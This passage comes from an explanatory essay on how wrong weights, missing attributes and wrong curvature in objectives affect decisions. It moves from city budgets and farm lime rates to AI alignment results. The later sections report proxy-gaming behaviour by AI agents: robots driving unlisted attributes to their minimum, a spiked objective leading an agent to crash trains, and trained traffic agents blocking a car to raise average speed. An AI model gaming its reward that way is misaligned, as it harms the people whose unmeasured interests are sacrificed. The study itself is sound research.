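| Frontier | Variance explained by equal weights | Share of the best value kept |
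|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight (a = 1.1) | under 1% | 71% |
| Quarter circle (a = 2) | 12% | 89% |
| Nearly a square corner (a = 8) | 38% | 98% |

The variance explained is so low partly because it counts mistakes about options that nobody would choose. Equal weights give the two ends of the quarter circle, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same score, although the first is worth three times as much as the second. This mistake lowers the correlation but loses no value, because a person using equal weights picks the middle of the arc. The share of value kept on the quarter circle is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the ones used, which is 0.89 here. Supporters of equal weights had calculated the same number as a correlation for uncorrelated attributes.

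A large loss is also possible when the correlation is high. Stillwell and Edwards made up an example with eight cars and four attributes, using random numbers for the scores. Four of the cars are dominated, and across the other four, equally weighted scores correlate at 0.90 with the true ones. But equal weights put the wrong car first, and the buyer loses 17% of the attainable value.

The loss from equal weights can be larger when there are more attributes. On a rounded frontier like the quarter circle, equal weights give at least 71% of the attainable value with two attributes, but the minimum is 50% with four. McClelland cites a real case in which the Automobile Club of Southern California had set weights for 11 attributes of cars. Of 24 cars, the one ranked first under the club's weights scored 68 points. The one ranked first under equal weights scored only 59 by the club's weights, a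 loss of 13%.

Other critics had objected to using correlation to judge weights. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, and that correlation is a good measure of whether options are in the right order. This is a fair defence when someone is choosing many options at once. A university that admits 100 of its 500 applicants will admit some with both lower test scores and lower grades than others it admits, so it can't consider only the frontier. Equal weights are safer for the university than for a council that has to pick a single plan.

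### Ranking attributes instead of measuring weights

McClelland did not conclude that people need precise weights. On a quarter-circle frontier with true weights of 0.25 and 0.75, any weight from 0.1 to 0.4 on the first attribute keeps at least 95% of the attainable value. Knowing which attribute matters more is often enough. On the nearly straight frontier, someone who knows only that can ignore the other attribute and lose less than 10%. Equal weights do better only if the true weights are between 0.47 and 0.53.

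Stillwell and Edwards cite a simulation that David Seaver ran in 1973, with 1,000 options and five attributes. The true weights were in the ratio 81 : 49 : 25 : 9 : 1. Scores based on equal weights correlated 0.75 with the true scores across all the options, but only 0.51 across the 100 that were not dominated. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are in the right order but much too close together, gave a correlation of 0.96 even among those 100. When Seaver reversed that order, the correlation was −0.16.

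An analyst can ask people to rank the attributes by how much the swing from worst to best on each one matters, then use a formula to turn the ranks into weights. The simplest formula, rank sum, gives three attributes weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Rank reciprocal uses 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, and sum reciprocal combines the two. Rank order centroid averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking.

The next table applies these formulas to the council's logarithmic budget, with clinics, parks and flood protection ranked in that order. It expresses each loss as an equivalent budget cut.

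| Formula | Weights | Loss if the true weights are 60, 38, 2 | Loss if they are 40, 35, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33, 33, 33 | 29% | 2% |
| Rank sum | 50, 33, 17 | 11% | 3% |
| Rank reciprocal | 55, 27, 18 | 13% | 4% |
| Sum reciprocal | 52, 30, 17 | 12% | 3% |
| Rank order centroid | 61, 28, 11 | 7% | 11% |

Every formula based on ranks is much better than equal weights when the true weights are very uneven. When the true weights are nearly equal, equal weights are slightly better than most of these formulas and much better than rank order centroid, which always gives the top attribute a large weight.

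Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, built a decision method on rank order centroid weights and defended it with a strategy they called "heroic approximation". Goodwin (2019), in *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method*, explains the reasoning behind this strategy, which is that a cruder model can still lead to better decisions if people can answer its questions more reliably. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, then tested three formulas based on ranks and found all three "surprisingly efficacious" at picking the best option, with rank order centroid the most accurate. According to Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, many analysts had until then thought equal weights worked well enough that it was often not worth asking for more information.

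Rank order centroid had less of an advantage in later simulations. In *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) generated a set of true weights for each simulated decision, gave each formula only the order of those weights, and checked whether it picked the option that was best under the true weights. They generated the weights in two ways, one imitating a person who divides a fixed number of points between the attributes and the other imitating a person who rates each attribute separately. A formula's hit rate is the share of decisions in which it picks the best option.

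| Attributes and options | How people set their weights | Equal | Rank sum | Sum reciprocal | Rank order centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Dividing points | 66% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| 3 and 3 | Separate ratings | 72% | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| 6 and 6 | Dividing points | 54% | 80% | 83% | 85% |
| 6 and 6 | Separate ratings | 63% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 9 and 9 | Dividing points | 47% | 76% | 81% | 84% |
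| 9 and 9 | Separate ratings | 59% | 87% | 83% | 76% |

Knowing the order of the weights raises the hit rate considerably in every row. The best formula depends on how people set their weights. Dividing points among the attributes tends to produce one dominant weight. With six attributes, the largest weight averages 0.41, compared with 0.30 when people rate each attribute separately. Rank order centroid does well when people divide points, and rank sum does well when they give separate ratings. Sum reciprocal is close to the best in both cases, so it is a sensible choice for an analyst who doesn't know which one applies.

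Evidence from real people also favours sum reciprocal. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had obtained in practice. On average, sum reciprocal came closest to those weights on all four measures used, while rank order centroid did relatively poorly.

A hit rate doesn't distinguish between a miss that loses almost nothing and one that loses half the value. For the quarter circle, the average loss can be calculated exactly. If the larger of two true weights is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, equal weights lose 12% of the attainable value on average, while rank order centroid weights (0.75 and 0.25) lose less than 3%. Both methods would have a hit rate of almost zero because there are so many options along the arc.

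Goodwin tested an even rougher method, which ranks both the attributes and the options on each attribute. In 250,000 simulated decisions, it did well on both hit rate and lost value. It beat the method of Edwards and Barron on large problems and was almost as good on small ones. Goodwin intended it for planners who must compare strategies under several possible futures. With four strategies, four attributes and four futures, the standard method would require 68 numerical judgments, some of them difficult.

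*Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* reports simulations in which people's judgments about weights are right on average but contain random errors. Depending on the size of the errors, asking for ratios between weights could lead to better decisions than asking only for a ranking.

### When the measured weights are rough too

These tests take one set of weights as correct, but the weights people state vary with the method of asking, including how the analyst groups the attributes. Analysts often group attributes under a few headings, then ask people to weight the headings and divide each heading's weight among its attributes. Suppose the city council has a heading for health, with four attributes, and one for the environment, with only flood protection. If the councillors weight the two headings equally and divide the health half evenly, each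 health attribute gets 12.5% and flood protection gets 50%. Listing all five attributes together might have produced weights much closer to 20% each.

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, looked for such effects in 61 real decisions about energy and the environment. Most earlier evidence had come from experiments with students. They found that the structure of the headings can substantially affect the weights, and that weighing by headings seems especially prone to distortion when some headings have more attributes under them than others.

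They found no sign that people tend to give every attribute the same weight, so equal weights are unlikely to be a good summary of what people say they want. But if rearranging the headings can double an attribute's weight, the stated weights already contain error, and replacing them with weights calculated from ranks may add little more. An analyst can try two arrangements of the headings and see whether they lead to different choices.

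### Flat profits on the farm

Agricultural economists have found the same tolerance for error in decisions about quantities. In *Thinking like an economist 24*, published on Pannell Discussions, David Pannell gives an example from the wheat-growing region of Western Australia, where farmers spread lime on acidic soils. In one situation, the most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 tonnes (a third less) to 4.3 tonnes (almost 60% more) gave a profit within 5% of the maximum.

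Pannell's range applies to errors in the quantity chosen, which a wrong weight can cause. A farmer who overestimates the price of wheat, for example, gives the harvest too much weight relative to the lime and spreads too much lime. The range shows how far such a mistake can move the quantity before it costs more than 5%.

The 5% is a share of the whole profit, though, and the same amount is a larger share of the profit that lime adds. Using no lime would be far worse than choosing any rate in the range.

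Pannell considers such flat stretches one of the most important empirical findings in economics, and was astonished that students so rarely hear about them. When a researcher named Jardine showed agronomists flat profit curves for fertiliser in the 1970s, their reactions included "blank incomprehension" and "incipient terror". A flat curve helps farmers because they can consider risk or cash flow when choosing a rate, and don't need to pay for very precise advice.

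### What analysts check in practice

In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet that would be more likely to stop a person from shooting back. Civil liberties groups and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, and asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets on those points. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. These led to the choice of a bullet that was more effective and less harmful than the one the police were using, and the city council accepted it.

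Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights. It was a success compared with the old bullet, but that comparison needs no weights. McClelland examined the choice among the best new bullets, which does depend on the weights. Only three of the 80 could have the highest weighted total of stopping power and low injury: the one that caused the least injury, the one with the most stopping power, and a compromise between them. The least injurious bullet is best when the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, the compromise is best between 0.33 and 0.54, and the bullet with the most stopping power is best above 0.54. McClelland then calculated how much value each choice would keep under different true weights, and some of the results are below.

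| True weight on stopping power | Least harmful bullet | Compromise | Most effective bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 65% | 100% |

If everyone agrees that the weight is between 0.33 and 0.54, they should choose the compromise without settling the exact number. If some think it is 0.2 and others 0.6, the compromise still keeps at least 85% of the attainable value whoever is right. If someone makes a good case for 0.7, the group needs to settle the question, because the compromise would lose more than a third of the value if 0.7 is right.

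Danielson describes checks of this kind as a standard part of serious decision analysis. McClelland's version works for any decision with a limited number of options. The analyst first discards the dominated options, then lists the sets of weights that reasonable people might hold and finds the best option under each. For every pair of sets, the analyst calculates how much value they would lose by choosing with one set if the other were true. Comparing whole sets of weights, instead of changing one weight at a time, also reveals cases where several small errors together change the choice.

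The city council with four plans can do this check in a few minutes. Plan B is the best choice if an appointment is worth between 7 and 14 park visits. If three councillors put the figure at 8, 11 and 13, all three should vote for plan B. If a fourth says 16, the council only has to decide whether an appointment is worth more than 14 visits. Even if 16 is right, choosing plan B loses 20 points out of 1,740, so another meeting may not be worth the time. But if the fourth councillor says 30 and is right, plan B loses 10% of the attainable value, equivalent to 10,000 appointments a year.

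## Wrong weights compared with missing attributes and wrong curvature

Suppose the council is dividing its £10 million between clinics and parks once more, and value rises with the square root of the money spent on each. The true weights are 0.51 for clinics and 0.49 for parks. If x and y are the two shares of the budget, the true value is

0.51√x + 0.49√y, with x + y = 1

The best split gives clinics 52% of the money. The table shows how the council splits the money if it maximises a faulty proxy instead, and how much of the attainable value it loses.

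| Proxy | What is wrong with it | Clinics / parks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49√x + 0.51√y | Weights swapped | £4.8m / £5.2m | 0.08% |
| 0.51√x | Parks left out | £10m / £0 | 28% |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | Right weights, no diminishing returns | £10m / £0 | 28% |

A proxy that leaves out parks is missing an attribute. A proxy that treats both values as linear has a curvature error, meaning it has the right attributes and weights but the wrong rate of diminishing returns. Either mistake results in closing every park. Each does as much harm as cutting the budget by 48%, while swapping the weights does as much harm as a 0.16% cut.

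The comparison is a little unfair because the errors differ in size. The swap changes each weight by about 4%, while leaving out parks is the same as cutting their weight to zero, a change of 100%. If the council gave parks a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.49 (and clinics 0.6), it would lose 1.6%. With 0.25 for parks it would lose 10%, and with 0.1 it would lose 21%. With 0.01, about a fiftieth of the proper weight, it would lose 27%, almost as much as if it had left parks out.

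The equal losses from the other two errors are also a coincidence. With two attributes, both errors put all the money into one of them, but with more attributes the losses differ. The losses below are for attributes that are equally important, except that one matters very slightly more, when value still rises with the square root of spending.

| Number of attributes | Half the weights 10% too high, half 10% too low | One attribute missing | Right weights, treated as linear |
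|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90% |

Forgetting one attribute in a hundred does no more harm here than getting every weight wrong by 10%. Ignoring diminishing returns is far worse, because the council then funds one service and closes ninety-nine. These figures depend on using square-root values, because with logarithmic values the loss from spending nothing on a service has no limit.

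### How wrong the curvature has to be

The square root corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2. The council could assume a different elasticity while keeping the right weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

| Elasticity the council assumes | Share for clinics | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 51% | 0.005% |
| 2 (correct) | 52% | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 88% | 8% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| Linear | 100% | 28% |

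The council can be wrong about the elasticity by a factor of five and lose almost nothing. The large losses come from proxies that are linear or very nearly linear.

Someone could easily end up with such a proxy. Suppose the council now splits its budget equally, and its analysts measure exactly how much good an extra pound would do in each service. They correctly find that a pound for clinics does about 4% more good than a pound for parks. If they use those two figures as fixed weights and maximise the total, the council spends everything on clinics, because the figures were accurate only near the current split and the fixed weights apply them to every split.

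The opposite mistake loses less in this case. If the values were linear and the council wrongly used square roots, it would split the money 52 to 48 and lose 2%. Assuming diminishing returns is therefore the safer guess when the weights are close together. With true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, assuming linear values is safer, because treating square roots as linear would lose 3%, while treating linear values as square roots would lose 4%.

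Simulations of ordinary decisions also suggest that curvature matters. *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* examines methods that estimate a person's values by asking questions as the decision proceeds. It concludes that analysts need to model the nonlinearities, which they can do by joining a few straight segments into a bent line. Methods that did this and asked people directly about trade-offs were highly robust to errors in the answers.

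Stewart (1996) then simulated choices among undominated options when the analyst's model left out some criteria, confused others, or relied on inconsistent answers. Adding up scores still identified the true preferences well if these flaws were moderate and the analyst had put enough effort into modelling how the value of each extra unit changes. This fits the council's case, where rough weights do little harm as long as the curvature is about right.

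### What happens to an attribute that nobody mentioned

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study missing attributes with a model of a human and a robot. The human values several attributes and always wants more of each. The robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a common resource, so more of one leaves less for the rest, and each has a lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on an outcome, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level.

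The proof is short. Suppose the robot has settled on an outcome in which some missing attribute is still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy's score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The score would rise, so the original outcome can't have been the highest-scoring one.

The argument does not depend on how much the missing attribute matters, so the result alone does not show that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives a case in which it is optimal. The true value is x + 2y, the two attributes can add up to at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. Since y is always the better use of resources, a robot that ignores x still maximizes the true value.

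The argument depends on the common resource. When the council had only four plans to choose from, forgetting park visits would have led it to plan A, which still provides 300,000 visits, and it would have lost 8%. If the law gave parks a budget the council couldn't transfer, forgetting parks would not take any money from them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only the first two in the proxy because those are the easiest to measure. The squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. In the simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off, and then fell below its starting point. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

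If no score can go below zero, the best outcome in this example is 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Optimizing the proxy gives about 7.1 on two attributes and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1, a loss of 29%. A proxy that included all four attributes, with two weights 10% too high and two 10% too low, would lose 0.5%.

Their main theorem is that, for any level of value, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually push the true value below that level if the missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the problem satisfies a condition called compactness. The condition is that, for any level of value, the feasible outcomes at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly speaking, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach an outcome that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

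Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds when value and cost are both sums over the attributes, cost always rises at some minimum rate, and the value gained per unit of cost never increases and shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Diminishing returns therefore make missing attributes more harmful, even though they keep the loss from small weighting errors low and kept Armstrong's robot returning to both ends of its corridor. A robot whose objective omits an attribute keeps taking resources from it, though each further unit lost may matter more than the last, and uses them on attributes where they do almost no good.

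They also consider two remedies. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The human can also keep revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most per unit of resources, which works if the robot changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If both remedies are used and the proxy always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least, the process converges to the best outcome. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, and these remedies require them to measure or control the very attributes they left out.

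In *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Kusumastuti and John (2024) removed some of the objectives from real analyses in fields such as energy planning and disaster management, and compared the results. The harm varied greatly, depending on how the attributes were correlated, how closely the options competed, and how unequal the weights were. For instance, leaving out an attribute may not change the choice if the options that do well on the listed attributes also tend to do well on the missing one. This is somewhat reassuring given the earlier studies Kusumastuti and John cite, in which people listed fewer than half of the objectives they later recognised as important.

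### When a missing attribute makes things worse than before

Neth has two criticisms of the main theorem, and both are convincing. The first is that the theorem depends on how low the missing attribute can go. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the feasible outcomes satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

This is equivalent to dividing a budget between two services. If 2ˣ and 2ʸ are the amounts spent on them, the council has 20 to spend, must spend at least 1 on each, and values each service at the base-2 logarithm of its spending. The best outcome is an even split, with x and y both about 3.32 and a total value of 6.64. A robot that maximises x alone ends up with x at 4.25 and y at zero.

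Neth distinguishes two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss compares the result with the best feasible outcome, as the loss used so far does. Actual proxy loss compares it with the starting point. The last row of the table changes the example so that y can fall to −10.

| Starting point (x, y) | Value at the start | Value after maximising x | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
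| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| (3, 3), with y able to fall to −10 | 6 | −5.7 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Compactness holds in all three cases, but in the second the proxy improves on the starting point. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us". A weighting error does far less harm in the same example. If the robot overrates x by 10% and underrates y by 10%, the ideal loss is about 0.015.

The second criticism is that requiring compactness excludes any measure of value with a floor. If the threshold for a good enough outcome is below that floor, every feasible outcome meets it, including those in which some attribute has fallen without limit, so the set of feasible outcomes that meet it is not bounded. But proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth squeezes the total x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve that keeps every outcome in the same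 order. The robot makes the same choice and ends up equally far from the best outcome in x and y, yet the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every outcome with the highest true value, at least one missing attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one missing attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible outcome that puts it at its minimum is worse than the start.

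Maximising the proxy never leads to the best outcome under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance, the stronger condition, it eventually leads to something worse than the status quo. Neither condition requires value to be unbounded. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, and Minimal Balance requires even less because it refers only to the best outcomes.

Maximising the proxy drives every missing attribute to its minimum, so Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. It is still useful because the council can use it to ask whether a city with no parks would be worse than the present one, however well it spent the money it saved. People can often answer that without knowing any weights.

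As its resources grow, a council whose objective leaves out an attribute can end up better off than before and still fall further short of the best it could have achieved. If the limit in Neth's example rises from 20 to 100, maximising x alone gives a total of 6.63, which is better than starting at (3, 3), so Actual Balance no longer holds. But the best feasible total also rises, to 11.29, and the ideal loss nearly doubles, from 2.40 to 4.66.

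Neth also uses the ideal loss to decide whether better information is worth getting. Finding and maximising the true objective is worthwhile when it gives up less value than the ideal loss. In the example with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, a council that had forgotten parks should be willing to give up more than a quarter of the attainable value to discover its mistake, while a council that had only swapped the weights should give up less than a thousandth.

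### A proxy that includes everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective can include every attribute people value and still lead to a bad outcome. They imagine a training method that guarantees that an AI agent's objective rises with each of these attributes. They call this objective a tradeoff proxy because it can differ from the true one only in how it trades the attributes off against each other.

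Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective rises with the number of meals served and with customers' satisfaction. If it buys better ingredients, it can afford to make fewer meals. The owners may hope for a compromise, but some tradeoff proxies lead the agent to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The general theorem applies whenever the feasible set is bounded. For any given low level of true value, there is a tradeoff proxy that brings the true value to that level or below as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit if and only if some point on the trade-off frontier is that bad.

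The easy half of the proof shows that if an agent whose objective rises with every attribute ends up somewhere bad, the frontier must contain a bad point. Such an agent never stops at an outcome if it could have more of one attribute without losing any other, so it ends up on the frontier. For the other half, Cross and colleagues pick any point on the frontier and construct an objective for which that point is the best outcome. No feasible outcome is at least as good as the chosen point on every attribute and better on one, so there is a gap between the feasible set and the region of such improvements. They draw a contour line through the gap that touches the feasible set only at the chosen point, then build the rest of the objective around that line.

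The theorem also covers the outcomes that missing attributes lead to. In Neth's example, the outcome with x at 4.25 and y at zero is on the frontier, so maximizing some objective that rises with both x and y gives the same outcome. The council's linear proxy, 0.51x + 0.49y, is also a tradeoff proxy because it rises with spending on both clinics and parks, but maximizing it still closes the parks.

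This doesn't contradict the earlier results about small errors, because the theorem puts no limit on how wrong the trade-offs are. A tradeoff proxy could give one meal as much weight as a million satisfied customers. In a milder case that Cross and colleagues mention, the true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, so the ratio of the weights is still wrong by a factor of four. The loss depends on the frontier, as the next table shows for the family of frontiers that McClelland used.

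| Frontier | Loss from using a + 2b instead of 2a + b |
|---|---|
| Straight | 50% |
| Quarter circle | 20% |
| Nearly a square corner (exponent of 8) | 3% |

On a quarter-circle frontier with equal true weights, maximizing a weighted sum loses 1% of the value if the sum overrates one attribute relative to the other by about a third. The loss reaches 10% if the attribute is overrated almost threefold, and 25% if sixteenfold. The frontier does contain bad points, but maximizing a proxy with nearly correct weights and the right curvature does not lead to them.

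A tradeoff proxy can rarely lead to the worst possible outcome. Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the feasible set contains a point that is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other feasible point. They give a tilted diamond as an example and describe such shapes as possible but not very natural. The restaurant agent may serve thousands of terrible meals, but it won't burn down the kitchen, because that would reduce both the number of meals and satisfaction.

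### Closeness everywhere

If counting every attribute isn't enough, what sort of similarity between the proxy and the true objective does protect against a large loss? One answer is that their scores must be close at every feasible outcome. Let T be the true value and P the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than e. If x is the outcome that comes top under T, and z the one that comes top under P, then

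T(z) ≥ P(z) − e ≥ P(x) − e ≥ T(x) − 2e

The outer steps hold because the two objectives differ by at most e, and the middle step holds because z scores highest under the proxy. The loss is therefore at most 2e, whatever the shape of the feasible set or the kind of error in the proxy. No smaller limit always holds. If two options are truly worth 10 and 8, and the proxy gives both 9, the gap is 1 and the loss can be 2.

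Adding a constant to the proxy doesn't change the choice, so we can first shift it up or down to minimize the largest gap. Doing this for the council's three faulty proxies gives the following figures, on a scale where the best split is worth 0.707.

| Error | Largest gap (e) | Limit on the loss (2e) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights swapped | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| Treated as linear | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
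| Parks left out | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The limit is almost exact for the linear proxy but about seventy times too high for the swapped weights, because it does not account for how little the choice changes when returns diminish.

Small weighting errors are safe when the attributes have limited ranges, because the resulting objective is then close to the true one at every outcome. The gap between the two at any outcome is the sum of each weight's error times its attribute's score. After shifting one objective by the best constant, twice the largest gap is at most the sum of the size of each weight's error times its attribute's range, the range bound derived earlier for linear objectives. When an attribute is missing, the gap grows with that attribute's contribution, however accurate the other weights are.

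For agents that learn from rewards, Skalse, Motwani and Gleave (2023) define a comparable family of distances between reward functions in *STARC*. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and that a large distance rules one out. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains one of these distances, which resembles the angle that Karwowski and colleagues use. It is near 0 if the two reward functions rank the agent's possible policies in almost the same order and near 1 if the orders are almost opposite. Nearly all pairs of reward functions score about 0.5, so a distance near 0 is a demanding standard.

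### Closeness on average

It is much easier to check that two objectives agree on most outcomes, or on average, but such agreement does not protect someone who picks the outcome that scores highest on the proxy. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
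| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are exactly right for three of the four settings, but it still crashes the trains. With twenty switches, the agent could be right about all but one of about a million settings and still choose a crash.

They prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. In this model, the researchers test an agent by sampling outcomes at random, and approve it if the chance of a noticeable disagreement is below some threshold. However strict the test is, some objective passes it and leads to the worst possible outcome. To construct one, Cross and colleagues slightly trim the highest and lowest values of the true objective. They then add a thin spike at the worst outcome, so that it receives the top score, and a thin pit at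 another outcome, so that the scores still run from 0 to 1. They can make the spike and the pit so narrow that a random sample will hardly ever land in either, but a powerful enough agent will go straight to the spike.

If the spike covers a millionth of the possible outcomes, researchers who check 10,000 random ones have a 99% chance of missing it. A spike this small needn't be very narrow in any direction. In a ten-dimensional world, a box a tenth as wide as the world in each dimension fills one ten-billionth of the space. Checking the worst outcome directly doesn't solve the problem, because a spike right beside it would do almost as much damage.

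Closeness everywhere is hard to guarantee because the largest gap can depend on a few outcomes that nobody has examined. Changing the objective at those outcomes alone can raise the gap from almost nothing to the maximum.

The effect of a slightly wrong weight grows steadily with the amount of the attribute, so it shows up at least faintly across the whole range of outcomes and cannot create a spike. Suppose a proxy has 100 independent attributes, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each weight is too high or too low by the same amount. After any constant difference is removed, the largest gap between the proxy and the true values is about 17 times the typical one. Someone who knows that the only errors are in the weights can therefore learn something about the worst case from the average gap. This inference fails if the agent can reach outcomes far outside the tested range.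 If the test covers only a tenth of an attribute's eventual range, the gap from an error in its weight can grow to ten times the largest one in the test.

Closeness on average does offer protection when an agent optimises less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend looking at designs such as the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which picks at random from the options that score best under its objective instead of always taking the top one. If a spike covers a millionth of the options and the agent picks from the top 1%, it has at most a one in 10,000 chance of landing on the spike. In exchange, it gives up whatever the very best options would have added over the rest of the top 1%.

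Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spiked objective as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Calculating a probability would require knowing which objectives a training process tends to produce. Some evidence suggests that machine-learning methods favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make the probability of any given objective as large or as small as one likes, so a useful estimate would need a stronger assumption about what is simple for a particular training process.

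## Experiments with misweighted rewards in trained agents

Cross and colleagues proved that catastrophic proxies exist, but it takes experiments to find out how often training on a faulty objective ends badly. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Designers who care about several things usually score each one and make the reward a weighted sum of the scores.

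The calculations so far assume that someone finds the outcome that scores highest under the wrong weights. Training often falls short of that outcome, and in several experiments this shortfall did more damage than any error in the weights.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic test of faulty rewards on four simulated tasks: controlling cars in motorway traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents by the true reward. They mainly compared neural networks of different sizes, the largest having a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

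| Task | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Harm to health penalised too little | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement penalised too little | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
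| Traffic | Speed measured only near the slip road | Partial coverage | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Missing attribute | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No |
| Insulin | Health risk used instead of cost | Wrong measure | Yes |

One of the four misweighted rewards lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five rewards with other faults. The sudden falls happened when larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour. When the reward was average speed, for example, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The more numerous cars on the motorway then never had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

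Misweighting looks more harmful in the rest of the data. The Riverraid reward that penalised jerky movement too little did no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also labelled some trained agents as acceptable or problematic. Of the traffic agents trained on misweighted rewards, 7 out of 10 were problematic on one road layout and 9 out of 12 on another. Of the agents trained on rewards with other faults, 22 out of 52 were problematic. These shares are weak evidence of how often misweighting does harm, because one of the researchers assigned the labels by comparing the agents with each other, and left out the ambiguous ones.

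Finer control could also lower the true reward. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the agent earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that the size of the errors is unknown. Pan and colleagues describe the misweighted rewards only in words, without giving the weights. The penalty on lane changes might have been 10% too low, or so close to zero that it was almost the same as leaving it out. So the experiments show that misweighting can do serious harm to a trained agent, but not whether a small error would.

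### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern in the Riverraid agent with geometry. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later visits less weight. The agent's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. Because this sum is linear in the frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, finding the best behaviour is a linear program with a solution at one of the solid's corners.

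Suppose a robot divides its day between cleaning and repairs. A full day of cleaning is truly worth 0.51 and a full day of repairs 0.49, but the proxy reward swaps these weights. The robot starts idle and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first does more of both tasks, with cleaning and repairs in the ratio 49 to 51, until its day is full and the true value has risen from zero to 0.4998. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing cleaning with repairs, which increases the proxy from 0.5002 to 0.51 but reduces the true value to 0.49.

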